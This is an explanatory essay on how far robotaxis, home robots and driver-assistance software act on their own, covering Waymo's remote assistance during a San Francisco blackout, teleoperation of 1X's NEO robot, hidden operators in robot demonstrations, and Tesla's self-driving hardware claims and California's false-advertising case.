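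Waymo later reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area during the peak of the outage. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it manually. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals, which matches the remaining 4 percent. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to confuse stops with cars, since the same car could stop at several junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

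Waiting times can grow quickly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in all. Normally 20 requests arrive each minute, and cars get an answer almost at once. A power cut then raises the rate to 60 a minute, so the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After four minutes, 80 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue waits two minutes, long enough to count as one of the commission's stops. After ten minutes, the wait is five minutes. If requests then fall to 30 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another 20 minutes, because staff answer only 10 more requests a minute than arrive.

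The real queue may have been worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff helped them mattered. He had seen other companies manage such queues poorly, and he suspected that treating each car as independent made the jam harder to clear. He was speculating, as Waymo had not yet published its explanation.

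SFCTA reports that at least three of the stopped cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a Waymo representative had told the commission only of a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

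Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Separating software from operations helps in deciding which department should fix the problem, but it treats the cars as the whole system. The cars sent requests to the staff as intended, and the staff answered as fast as they could. The service failed because its makers had combined a cautious software rule with a limited number of staff.

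Waymo's changes to its software after the outage were clearer than its changes to staffing. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the company can now inform its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals needn't ask remote staff. Waymo also told supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that it gave no number of additional staff. The fleet-wide message should work in the next power cut, but it would help less in an emergency that Waymo hadn't anticipated, such as an earthquake that left rubble in the streets, or if the mobile network failed and the message couldn't reach the cars.

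Remote staff may also be unable to help for reasons other than a queue. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it away because it was in the way at the scene of a shooting in Austin.

### Was it still Level 4?

A Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Smith argues that stopping at a dark junction isn't enough to meet this requirement. If a car pauses in an active lane to wait for help when a human driver would not, he considers Level 3 arguably the better classification. He has pressed SAE for years to set a minimum standard for the condition.

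Waymo has a fair defence under SAE's text, which allows a stop in the car's current path and doesn't lower a car's level for poor performance. At Level 3 one would also expect a person to take over the driving, and nobody did. But a minimal risk condition is meant for trips that can't or shouldn't continue, and the waiting cars were set to continue as soon as somebody answered. The definition hardly addresses that state. Smith's proposal would address it by making the place where a car waits part of the test.

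Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggests a still lower classification. He argues that a Waymo car could count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it asks for help and as Level 4 again afterwards, because providing even one input can make a person a driver. This fits SAE's definitions less well, since a Level 2 driver supervises the car and completes its observation of the road, whereas a Waymo assistant answers one question and moves on to another car. His argument is more persuasive for the school bus, where the assistant seems to have supplied the judgement about the road that the car needed to decide whether to proceed.

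In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance against a guideline from the industry consortium AVSC (2023) and, according to Waymo, confirmed that it followed the guideline. The guideline excludes direct control of the vehicle, so the audit is some evidence that Waymo's staff do not drive the cars. In describing the audit, Waymo mentions training and daily operations, but not how the service copes with a sudden surge in requests.

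### Rules for remote staff

California regulates remote staff partly by what happens on the road. Its Public Utilities Commission, which oversees passenger services, defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car can't proceed without outside assistance. The count therefore reflects both the car and its remote staff, since a stop becomes reportable when help is slow, whatever the reason. A car that got an answer in ten seconds would not be counted, so the figures don't replace the missing number of requests for help.

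The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits to test and operate driverless cars, also has rules about remote staff. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey in March 2026 that it trains its remote staff as those rules require. A separate state law, AB 1777, requires companies to be reachable by emergency services and to keep their cars out of areas those services have closed off. Since July 2026, it has also allowed police to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. San Francisco officials cited the law's requirements at the March hearing on the power cut.

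Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A car would probably still qualify if a remote assistant answered occasional questions from it. It would not qualify if an employee watched the road through its cameras with a finger on a brake button, even if they never pressed it.

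The Act provides for licensed operators, who must detect and deal with problems during journeys without a responsible person on board. An overloaded assistance desk would therefore fall under the operator's licence, whatever automation level the maker had assigned to the car. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027 and to offer permits for pilot passenger services before then.

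The difference between advice and driving also matters for where staff can work. In 2023 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended prohibiting remote driving from abroad for the time being. BSI (2023), the UK's standards body, bases its definition of remote assistance on SAE's and excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention. A ban on remote driving from abroad would therefore stop Waymo's staff in the Philippines from steering a car in London, but would not by itself stop them from sending advice to it.

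The office of Senator Edward J. Markey says there are no US federal standards for remote assistance. His office has announced a bill that would set rules on where remote staff work, their qualifications and connection delays, and would require companies to report on their operations. The reporting requirement would have been the most useful of these in San Francisco, particularly if companies had to disclose their longest waiting times as well as their averages.

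## Home robots with remote operators

Waymo's remote staff advise its cars but do not drive them. Staff at the robotics company 1X can control its home robot, NEO, more directly, using a virtual-reality headset to move the robot's arms themselves. This is called teleoperation. 1X offers it as a feature of the product, so any account of what NEO can do has to specify whether it includes help from a remote operator.

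### What 1X promised and what NEO did

NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit. 1X began taking orders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. In the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) wrote that owners could give NEO a list of chores, such as folding laundry and organising shelves, and come back to a cleaner home. For the first day, they promised only that NEO could open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. If NEO didn't know a chore, the owner could book a "1X Expert" to guide it.

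The Wall Street Journal tested the robot at 1X's headquarters that month. Fortune (2025) reports that NEO did none of the Journal's tasks autonomously. An operator in another room controlled it with a VR headset and hand controllers. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* adds that NEO took more than a minute to bring a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and that it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The operator knew how to fold a shirt, so at least part of the slowness must have come from the robot's body and controls, and a better AI model might not remove that part.

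In its launch material, 1X had marked two scenes as autonomous, one of NEO getting the door and one of it putting away dishes. According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), the reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed this out the day after the launch, and 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replied that everything shown as AI was "100% autonomous". Børnich also hoped to ship "a mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026". SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that he admitted the quality of its work wouldn't be great at first. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a task that takes more than 30 seconds is probably too much for the robot on its own.

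1X's launch-day page promised early NEO owners "basic autonomy", while its *NEO* page states that the robot "works autonomously by default". The two descriptions are compatible because "by default" describes how NEO works when nobody has booked an expert, and a robot can work that way all day and still be unable to do the laundry.

At launch, no customer could use any of these abilities. Putting away dishes was a withheld capability, because 1X could demonstrate it but buyers had not yet received their robots. Folding laundry without an operator was a planned capability, unless 1X had a working version that it chose not to show.

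### How an operator takes over

SMARTmania explains that an expert can connect to NEO only after the owner schedules a session and then lets the expert in with a spoken command or through an app. Lights around the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control. The expert, who works for 1X in the United States, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at roughly adult eye level and can hear through the robot's microphones, as BGR notes.

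1X promises to blur people in the operator's video and lets owners mark rooms that its robot, NEO, may not enter. Blurring people doesn't hide the letters on the kitchen table. Marking a room protects it better but makes NEO less useful, because it won't clean a forbidden bathroom even when working by itself. 1X also blocks all cooking at first.

In the Journal's test, the remote operator made the robot's movements. 1X's launch-day page had described experts as people who "remotely supervise" the robot, which sounds more like the remote assistance Waymo gives its cars. The owner can also control the robot's movements from anywhere in the world with the app and a VR headset. The external control system is then the customer, and nobody at 1X is involved.

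Each session with an expert also produces training data. Cameras record the robot's view, the controls record the expert's movements, and 1X trains its model to produce similar movements in similar situations. SMARTmania reports that owners can refuse to share their data and still use the robot. If an owner shares data, recordings of an expert folding towels may help a later version of the model fold them without an expert.

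### NEO in late 2026

Private customers were apparently still waiting for their robots in early November 2026. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, called NEO "upcoming" and wrote that 1X's chief executive had promised to get robots into homes before the end of the year. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the same deadline. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reported that 1X was still taking refundable $200 deposits in the autumn.

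The factory in Hayward, California, was producing robots by then. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the robots went to internal testing, validation and research before any customer received one. In 1X's *NEO Factory*, Børnich wrote that more employees needed robots at home and that work would continue until the product was ready for a general audience. Oitzman, of the trade publication The Robot Report, notes that the first year's production had sold out within five days of the launch.

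The employees' robots are good evidence that 1X can run NEO in real homes, but weak evidence of what buyers will get, because employees know which requests the robot handles well and can report a fault to the colleague who wrote the software. 1X also announced a new "World Model" meant to let NEO learn from video, and claimed in a press release that NEO could now act across "countless scenarios". The claim doesn't include a count of scenarios or a success rate, which would be more useful than a count.

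Koetsier describes a video published by 1X's chief designer in which someone asks a NEO head, rejected by the factory and resting on some books, to pick a film. The television opens its menu and starts *The Lord of the Rings*. The head's cameras, microphones, speakers and internet connection are enough for this task, so a demonstration of a complete NEO choosing a film would show nothing about its arms and legs.

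### Robots that include their control system

The 2021 edition of ISO 8373, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for basic robotics terms, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". It defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". According to a note to the definition of a robot, a robot includes its control system, the hardware and software that control and monitor what it does.

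The note doesn't require the control system to be inside the robot's body. If a server in another city computes the robot's movements, the server counts as part of the robot, so the person who buys the machine in the living room owns only part of the robot. If two neighbours' machines use the same server, that server is part of both robots.

A human operator fits less well, because a person is neither hardware nor software. ISO uses a separate term, "robotic device", for machines that use robot technology but lack some characteristic of a robot, such as a teleoperated manipulator. NEO is arguably still a robot while an expert is connected, because ISO's definition of a robot requires only "a degree" of autonomy. Two hand controllers can't set every joint of a walking machine, so software must be keeping NEO upright while the expert reaches for a towel. However, NEO doesn't fold the towel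 autonomously during the session.

ISO's definition of autonomy also excludes some machines that nobody is controlling. A humanoid that does a backflip by replaying recorded commands, without adjusting to what it senses, isn't autonomous even though it has no operator. A machine that uses its sensors to balance during a fixed dance routine is partly autonomous, because it adjusts to what it senses but doesn't choose its next move.

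A yes-or-no definition doesn't help much with such mixtures. In the 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for grading them, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). It rates a system on three scales: how independent it is of people, how complex its task is, and how difficult its environment is. Under ALFUS, people normally assign the goals, so asking NEO for a glass of water doesn't make it less autonomous.

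NEO would get several ratings on these scales. When it opens the front door by itself, it scores high on independence and low on task complexity. When an expert operates it to fold laundry, the task is more complex but NEO scores lower on independence. Putting away dishes in a room that 1X has arranged is easier than doing it in a kitchen the robot has never seen, though the movements may look the same on video. ALFUS does not settle how much weight to give each scale, and a buyer who wants help with laundry should probably ignore an average and look at the rating for laundry in an unfamiliar home.

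### Where the controller is

A home robot's decisions can come from a model in its body, a model on a server or a human operator. An onlooker watching the robot clear a table may not be able to tell which is in control, but the parts that perform the task differ, as does the effect of a broken connection.

| What decides the movements | What performs the task | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
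| Model on board | The body alone, including its computer | The task can continue |
| Model on a server | Body, connection and server together | The body needs a simpler program of its own to stop safely |
| Human operator | The machine parts and the operator together | The task stops unless the robot can also do it alone |

Google DeepMind has built robot models for the first two arrangements. Gemini Robotics, released in March 2025, receives camera pictures and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements. According to its technical report, most of the network ran in a data centre and a small final part, the decoder, ran on the robot's own computer. Going from a picture to a batch of movements took about 250 milliseconds, and the robot carried out 50 movements a second. In 250 milliseconds it makes

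$$0.25 \times 50 = 12.5 \text{ movements}$$

so each batch must contain at least 13 if the robot isn't to pause while waiting for the next. The batch hides the delay as long as the connection works. If the connection fails, the robot runs out of instructions in a fraction of a second, and the decoder can't replace the missing network.

In June 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics On-Device, which runs on the robot's own computer without a network. Google recommended it for places with a poor connection and for tasks where delay matters, but Google's larger model still performed better overall. A maker therefore has to choose between a more capable robot that depends on a network and a less capable one that doesn't. This difference in capability shrinks as the processors that fit in a robot's body get faster.

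Under ISO's definition, a robot run from a server can be as autonomous as one run by its onboard computer, because a server isn't a human. A robot can clear tables without anyone's help and still be unable to work when the router is off. SAE's standard for cars would call the server-run version "cooperative" because it relies on a network. For a home robot, it seems clearer to report independence from people and independence from the network separately.

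Running the model on the robot itself doesn't make it better at new tasks. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that systems such as Gemini Robotics can perform complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. More recently, however, Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* described how GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did not design for robots, can control a robot arm from video and teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. OpenAI's customers reach Astra over a network, so the arm and the server did the painting together. Painting a bridge once is also easier than doing the same job hundreds of times a day for years, a point the article makes about robots in general.

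NEO probably combines all three arrangements. It carries a powerful Nvidia computer, Jetson Thor, which an Nvidia executive quoted by Oitzman calls its brain, so it can do much of the computation for movement on board. It also has Wi-Fi and 5G, which an expert needs to control it remotely. NEO may well finish opening a door if the connection fails, but a task that an expert is controlling, such as folding a sheet, is left unfinished.

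A two-armed machine fixed to a table can safely freeze when it loses its connection, but a humanoid that freezes mid-step falls over. At the Computex trade fair in June 2026, a robot from the German company Neura Robotics walked on stage with a tray of Qualcomm equipment and soon fell backwards. According to Inc. Russia, Qualcomm said a communication failure had triggered the robot's safe-fall mode. If that is right, the safety program worked as intended, but the same response could be dangerous at the top of a staircase. SlashGear reports that a Tesla robot collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its operator apparently disconnected, but nobody has shown that the disconnection caused the collapse.

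Even engineers can find such failures difficult to explain. In *Behind the Curtain*, published by the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech, a researcher who spent a year in a robotics laboratory describes a four-legged robot that broke down after losing its connection to its control system. Two engineers laughed when the researcher asked what went wrong, because there were "thirty possibilities". A home robot's maker should therefore deliberately test the loss of the connection during different tasks, instead of assuming that the robot will stop as planned.

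### Who is moving the robot in the video

The best-known case of an undeclared operator is Tesla's October 2024 event, where Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests. SMARTmania reports that people remotely controlled part of the robots' work and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did not mention this on stage. The event is weak evidence of what Optimus could or could not do alone at the time, because a robot with an operator may also be able to do some of the same things without one. Two years later, it is not evidence of what the current version can do.

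Smaller demonstrations have used the same method. *Behind the Curtain* describes a conference speaker who asked his humanoid for a hug and got one, while an operator just out of the audience's view controlled its every movement. At a robot race, four engineers accompanied one team's humanoid along the course, but the camera showed only the robot. Two of the engineers held a frame to catch it if it fell, and the other two steered it by keyboard and remote control.

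DonanımHaber's *MIT'ten çarpıcı rapor* reports that such hidden operators are common across the industry and attributes the finding to a comprehensive report by MIT. The source is actually an article in MIT Technology Review, a magazine the university owns, not a scientific study. The Turkish article's details about VR headsets, trade-fair robots and workers in motion-capture suits are not in the magazine's text, so they need a separate source. The general claim has other support from Black (2026), whose business column *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* makes a similar claim that videos of robots doing backflips or dancing usually involve a person with a remote control or a program that is useful for nothing else.

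On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked how makers labelled ten of their own videos. Three, all from the American company Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous. One from AGIBOT was partly labelled. Five carried no statement: three from Boston Dynamics and one each from Unitree and UBTECH. Token Runner did not check the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions. None of the videos stated when a person was steering.

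The survey shows that viewers often can't tell whether somebody is steering the robot. Its ten videos, chosen by a small outlet, can't establish how common operators are, and a missing label doesn't mean that a robot had one. Unitree had labelled a different video "Fully Autonomous" in September, so it could have labelled its October launch the same way if that was true. 1X's post of its launch video on X, which had 69 million impressions, had no label in its text either, although the company had marked individual scenes.

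Some makers now advertise their operators. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, announced a factory robot called AIR that begins every job under human control, so that it is productive from its first shift. The company records each run and trains its model on the recordings until AIR can do the job itself, typically within a month. An operator then remains available for unfamiliar situations. A factory manager who reads the announcement knows that a person will be controlling the robot at first. The company also cites 98 percent reliability on a cable-handling task, but that figure is for its older two-armed machine, not AIR.

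### Eighty percent or seventeen

Once a maker admits that people do some of the work, it will want to give the share that the machine does alone. That share depends heavily on the unit. Suppose a home robot completes 100 chores in a week. It does 80 of them by itself, each lasting one minute, such as switching off lights and opening doors. An operator does the other 20, which are loads of laundry and similar jobs lasting 20 minutes each. By count, the robot is 80 percent autonomous. By time, its share is

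$$\frac{80 \times 1}{80 \times 1 + 20 \times 20} = \frac{80}{480} \approx 17\%$$

Both figures are correct. An owner can use the count to learn how often a stranger will look through the robot's cameras, provided each chore needs a separate session. The time shows how long the stranger will be looking, which is 6 hours and 40 minutes in this week.

A teleoperator can move only one robot at a time, while a Waymo assistant can serve many cars in turn. If an operator cost the maker $20 an hour, this household would need about $133 of labour a week, or $578 a month, which is more than NEO's subscription price. These numbers are invented, but labour costs like these would give a maker a reason to automate the long chores first.

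The share of time has a serious weakness as a measure of progress, because an improvement and a defect can raise it by the same amount. Suppose the robot learns to do five of the long chores by itself, still in 20 minutes each. Its share rises to 180 minutes out of 480, or 37.5 percent. If it instead learns nothing and takes three times as long to do the short chores, they take 240 minutes out of 640, which is also 37.5 percent.

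One remedy is to weight each chore by the time a person would need to do it by hand. If a short chore takes a person half a minute and a long one eight minutes, the robot initially does 40 of the 200 minutes of work itself, or 20 percent. Learning five long chores raises this to 40 percent, and slowing down leaves it at 20. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 uses human performance as a reference for a similar reason. A maker could also publish operator minutes per hundred chores, which would fall from 400 to 300 if the robot learned the five long chores and stay at 400 if it slowed down.

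Chores that the robot and operator share are harder to count. If the operator takes over for two minutes of a 20-minute job, the robot did 90 percent of it by time, but it might have failed completely without that help. In the tests of its Helix 2.5 model, published in September 2026, Figure stops an attempt if a person has to intervene for safety and counts it as a failure, according to Token Runner. Such help therefore can't raise the score.

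Figure tested its robots on whole tasks, such as folding towels, making beds and tidying living rooms, in 30 homes that the model had not seen in training. The robots succeeded in 56 percent of attempts. An otherwise identical model trained without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded in 9 percent. Market Business News judges 56 percent too low for everyday chores, and Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved. Figure ran the tests itself, so outsiders still need to repeat them, but the results are more informative than a flawless one-minute video filmed in a familiar home.

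If an operator finished each of Figure's failed attempts, nearly every bed would get made, but the robot would still have made only 56 percent of them alone. A household that only wants the bed made could be satisfied with that system. Someone predicting what the model will do without an operator should use the 56 percent rate.

### What an autonomy claim has to state

A claim that a home robot works autonomously is clear enough to check only if it includes the following:

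- the whole task, where it started and ended, and whether the video was cut or sped up
- what people did during the attempt, including steering, giving advice, resetting objects, holding the robot and watching with a stop button
- where the model ran, and what the robot does if it loses the connection halfway through
- whether the model had trained in that room or with those objects, and what anyone moved beforehand to make the task easier
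- how many attempts the maker made, how many succeeded, and how it counted those in which a person intervened
- for a share of work, whether it is a share of chores or of time, and which chores it includes
- the software version and date, and whether customers can use that version now

1X's labels on its launch scenes cover part of the second item, and its description of Expert Mode covers more of it. Figure's test covers several items but provides little evidence of what would happen without a network. An "autonomous" label leaves out most of the list, though it still gives viewers more information than an unlabeled video does.

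The second item needs detail because people can help the robot before the camera starts. *Behind the Curtain* opens with a humanoid that removed the cap from a bottle late one night after months of failure. Engineers had guided its movements by hand and arranged the space to suit its limits. The success took up one second of the demonstration video. Even if no one was controlling the robot during that second, a buyer couldn't expect the same result with a different bottle on a different table.

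### The shopping app Nate

Hiding human work can also lead to criminal charges. The American shopping app Nate let users buy from any online shop with one tap, supposedly by using AI to fill in the order form. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app needed human intervention only in unusual cases, when its automation rate was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors, many of them in the Philippines, allegedly entered the orders by hand.

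A customer who ordered shoes through Nate could have received them whether software or contractors completed the purchase. The app and its contractors together could do what the app advertised, and that was the system's usable capability. The alleged lie was about which parts of the system did the work. This mattered most to investors, because software can handle ten times as many orders at little extra cost, while a company that relies on people needs roughly ten times as many workers. So the prosecutors described the investors as the victims.

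1X and Embodied AI also use people to do work the companies hope to automate, but they disclose this, so buyers and investors can take the cost into account. The case against Saniger concerns what he told investors, and using contractors would not have been fraud in itself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of investments, brought a parallel civil suit. Each criminal charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, but an indictment is only an accusation, which prosecutors must prove in court unless the defendant pleads guilty.

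## Capability promised for later: Tesla's driving software and medical devices

Prosecutors accuse Nate's founder of lying about what his app could already do. A company can also charge for a capability that it openly expects to deliver later, as Tesla did for years with software that was supposed to let its cars drive themselves. Makers of medical devices also plan future changes to their software. In the United States, they can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the plan in advance, but the device itself must meet the agency's requirements based on what it does now.

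### The hardware claim of October 2016

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it built from then on would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" at a level of safety well above a human driver's. *All Tesla cars in production to now have full self-driving hardware* (Burgess, 2016) lists eight cameras, 12 ultrasonic sensors and a forward-facing radar, and gives 2017 as the earliest date for the software to use them. Elon Musk told reporters that the hardware was fully capable of "Level 5 autonomy", SAE's highest level.

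Cars bought that November had more hardware than those bought a few months earlier, but at first they could do less. The Drive reported that Tesla had limited some existing features, including automatic emergency braking and lane holding, while it calibrated the new sensors.

Tesla sold the driving software as an expensive option called Full Self-Driving (FSD), but the hardware claim applied to every car. It later replaced the computers in FSD buyers' cars with a new one, Hardware 3, and still claimed that this was enough, according to IT之家's *特斯拉为 HW3 车主开放 FSD 转移方案，购新车同步可享折扣* (2026).

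Musk withdrew the claim in April 2026, telling investors that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD" (Teslarati, *Tesla plans to resolve its angriest bunch of owners*). He said its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory, was an eighth of that of the next computer, Hardware 4, also called AI4. Upgrading an older car would mean replacing its cameras as well as its computer. In December he added that Tesla had expected a threefold difference, and he blamed the larger gap on a flaw in a part of the chip that another company had designed (Teslarati, *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for*, 2026).

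### Why nobody could know that the hardware was enough

Tesla's 2016 sentence reads like a description of the car, much like a statement that it has four doors. But a car's computer and sensors are sufficient for self-driving only if somebody can find parameters, $\theta$, that work with them:

$$\text{hardware } H \text{ is sufficient} \iff \text{some } \theta \text{ runs on } H \text{ and drives safely}$$

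To prove that a car's hardware is sufficient for safe self-driving, a company has to train the network, load its parameters into the car and test it. In 2016 Tesla could measure the cameras' range and the computer's speed, but not how large a network it would need, because nobody had trained one that could drive safely.

Memory bandwidth is a good example of a limit that depends on the network. Unless a network is small enough to stay in the fast memory beside the processor, the computer has to read its parameters from main memory each time it works through a new set of camera pictures. If the network has $N$ parameters of $b$ bytes each and has to respond $f$ times a second, the bandwidth $B$ must satisfy

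$$B \geq N \times b \times f$$

Suppose a network has one billion one-byte parameters and has to respond 20 times a second. Reading every parameter for each response takes 20 gigabytes a second. A new computer that delivers 240 gigabytes a second can run this network, and so can an old one that delivers 30. A network with ten times as many parameters needs 200 gigabytes a second. The new computer can still run it at full speed, but the old one can respond only three times a second. A car going 30 miles per hour would then travel 4.5 metres between responses instead of 0.7.

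The gigabyte figures in the example are invented, but both of its ratios come from Musk. He says the old computer has an eighth of the new one's bandwidth, and techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* reports his claim that version 15 of the software has roughly ten times as many parameters as the version it replaces. Tesla has not published the actual numbers.

Proving that hardware is insufficient is also hard, because engineers might still find a smaller network that drives safely, for example by storing parameters with less precision or training a small network to copy a large one. Musk's April 2026 statement is therefore also partly a prediction, but it has better support than the 2016 claim because Tesla now has networks that drive taxis and presumably knows roughly how much memory bandwidth they need.

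Tesla can't simplify the traffic in San Francisco to suit its computer, whereas programmers can design a game to fit a console. This difference weakens a defence Tesla could offer, that firms often sell hardware before the software for it exists. Games consoles, for example, go on sale without objection before most of their games have been written.

In its 2016 announcement, Tesla worded a forecast as a description. A more careful announcement would have listed the cameras and the computer, said that Tesla expected them to be enough, and explained what buyers would get if they weren't. The list would be a description that anyone can check, the expectation would be a forecast, and the explanation would be a promise that a court can enforce.

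### What each computer can do in late 2026

Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to customers in November 2026. It remains an SAE Level 2 driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road at all times. The table draws mainly on *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) and Teslarati's *Tesla's Unsupervised FSD future likely to bring Starlink to every model*.

| Computer | Where it is | Driving software | Prospect of driving unsupervised |
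|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3 | Cars sold from about 2019 to 2023 | A reduced version, "v14.3 Lite", supervised | None, according to Musk |
| AI4 (Hardware 4) | Newer cars | Version 15 for a first group of US customers, supervised | Tesla expects the first customer cars in about the second quarter of 2027 |
| AI4.5 | Tesla has named no cars or date | None yet | Musk calls it a relatively small improvement on AI4 |
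| AI5 | Planned for the Optimus robot | None in cars | Musk considers AI4 enough for cars |

A car's capabilities also depend on the country. Playtech.ro's *Tesla riscă un proces colectiv în Europa* reports that Tesla released supervised FSD in Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania only for cars with the newer computer. An owner in Brussels with the older Hardware 3 can therefore use fewer driving features than an owner of the same model in California.

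Tesla's safety figures for FSD come from cars with a person who can brake, so they can't show how well the cars would do without a driver. For the 12 months covered by its October report, Tesla counted about 6 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, compared with 660,000 for the average US driver. Tesla bases its claim that FSD is nine times safer than a human on this comparison. Teslas that people drove themselves with the active safety features on went about 2 million miles per major collision, a third of the distance with FSD. Nobody has independently audited these numbers.

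Unsupervised driving is partly a withheld capability for cars with AI4. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, has said that the company's own taxis run the same software as version 15, and Tesla has begun carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. But techAU reports that customers' cars would first have to be allowed into the taxi service's permitted areas and added to its fleet management system. Within those areas, a customer's car mostly lacks access to parts of the system that Tesla already has. The capability is still only planned for towns where Tesla has never run a driverless car.

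Tesla keeps moving the date by which it expects its cars to drive themselves. In January 2021 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself more reliably than a person that year. In April 2026 he said customers would "probably" get unsupervised driving in the fourth quarter. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Elluswamy estimated the second quarter of 2027, so the expected wait was about as long as it had been in April. According to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026), Musk told shareholders in December that unsupervised FSD would work worldwide in 2027, though governments might delay it.

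Tesla's plan for owners of Hardware 3 cars is less definite. In April Musk offered discounted trade-ins and said Tesla would also offer upgrades, but would need small factories in major cities to do them efficiently. In December he agreed that owners who had paid for FSD could transfer it to a new car and get a discount, but he gave no amount, date or conditions. IT之家 points out that this only helps people who buy another Tesla, and offers nothing to those who relied on the hardware claim but never bought the software.

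Stumpf, in *One Owner Just Did What Tesla Couldn't*, describes how Mike Gapinski, a Polish hacker, put a Hardware 4 computer and new cameras into his 2022 Model 3. He could reuse the camera wiring with adapters. The car drove, though it still showed some error codes in August 2026. His work is good evidence that the parts can fit, but it doesn't show what millions of upgrades would cost or whether his car drives as well as one built with the newer computer.

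### The California DMV's case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations of false advertising against Tesla in November 2023. It objected to the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to a sentence about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla had used this wording since May 2021, mainly on its website. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features couldn't operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared, and still couldn't in December 2025.

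The sentence about trips began with what the system "is designed to be able to" do. An engineer might read that as a goal, but a shopper would probably read it as a description of the car. "Capability" is just as unclear, because it can mean something the car does now or might do after an update. Electrek (2026) quotes the administrative law judge's finding that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

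In a court filing quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), Tesla argued that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they didn't make the car autonomous. This is a fair point about safety, since a driver who has read the warnings knows to watch the road. The warnings are less helpful to someone deciding whether to pay for the option, because they don't cover whether the car will ever become autonomous. Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016. The DMV's delay in acting might justify a milder penalty, but it gave buyers no information about the features.

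After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California. The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" to avoid a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The added word means that the system includes the driver.

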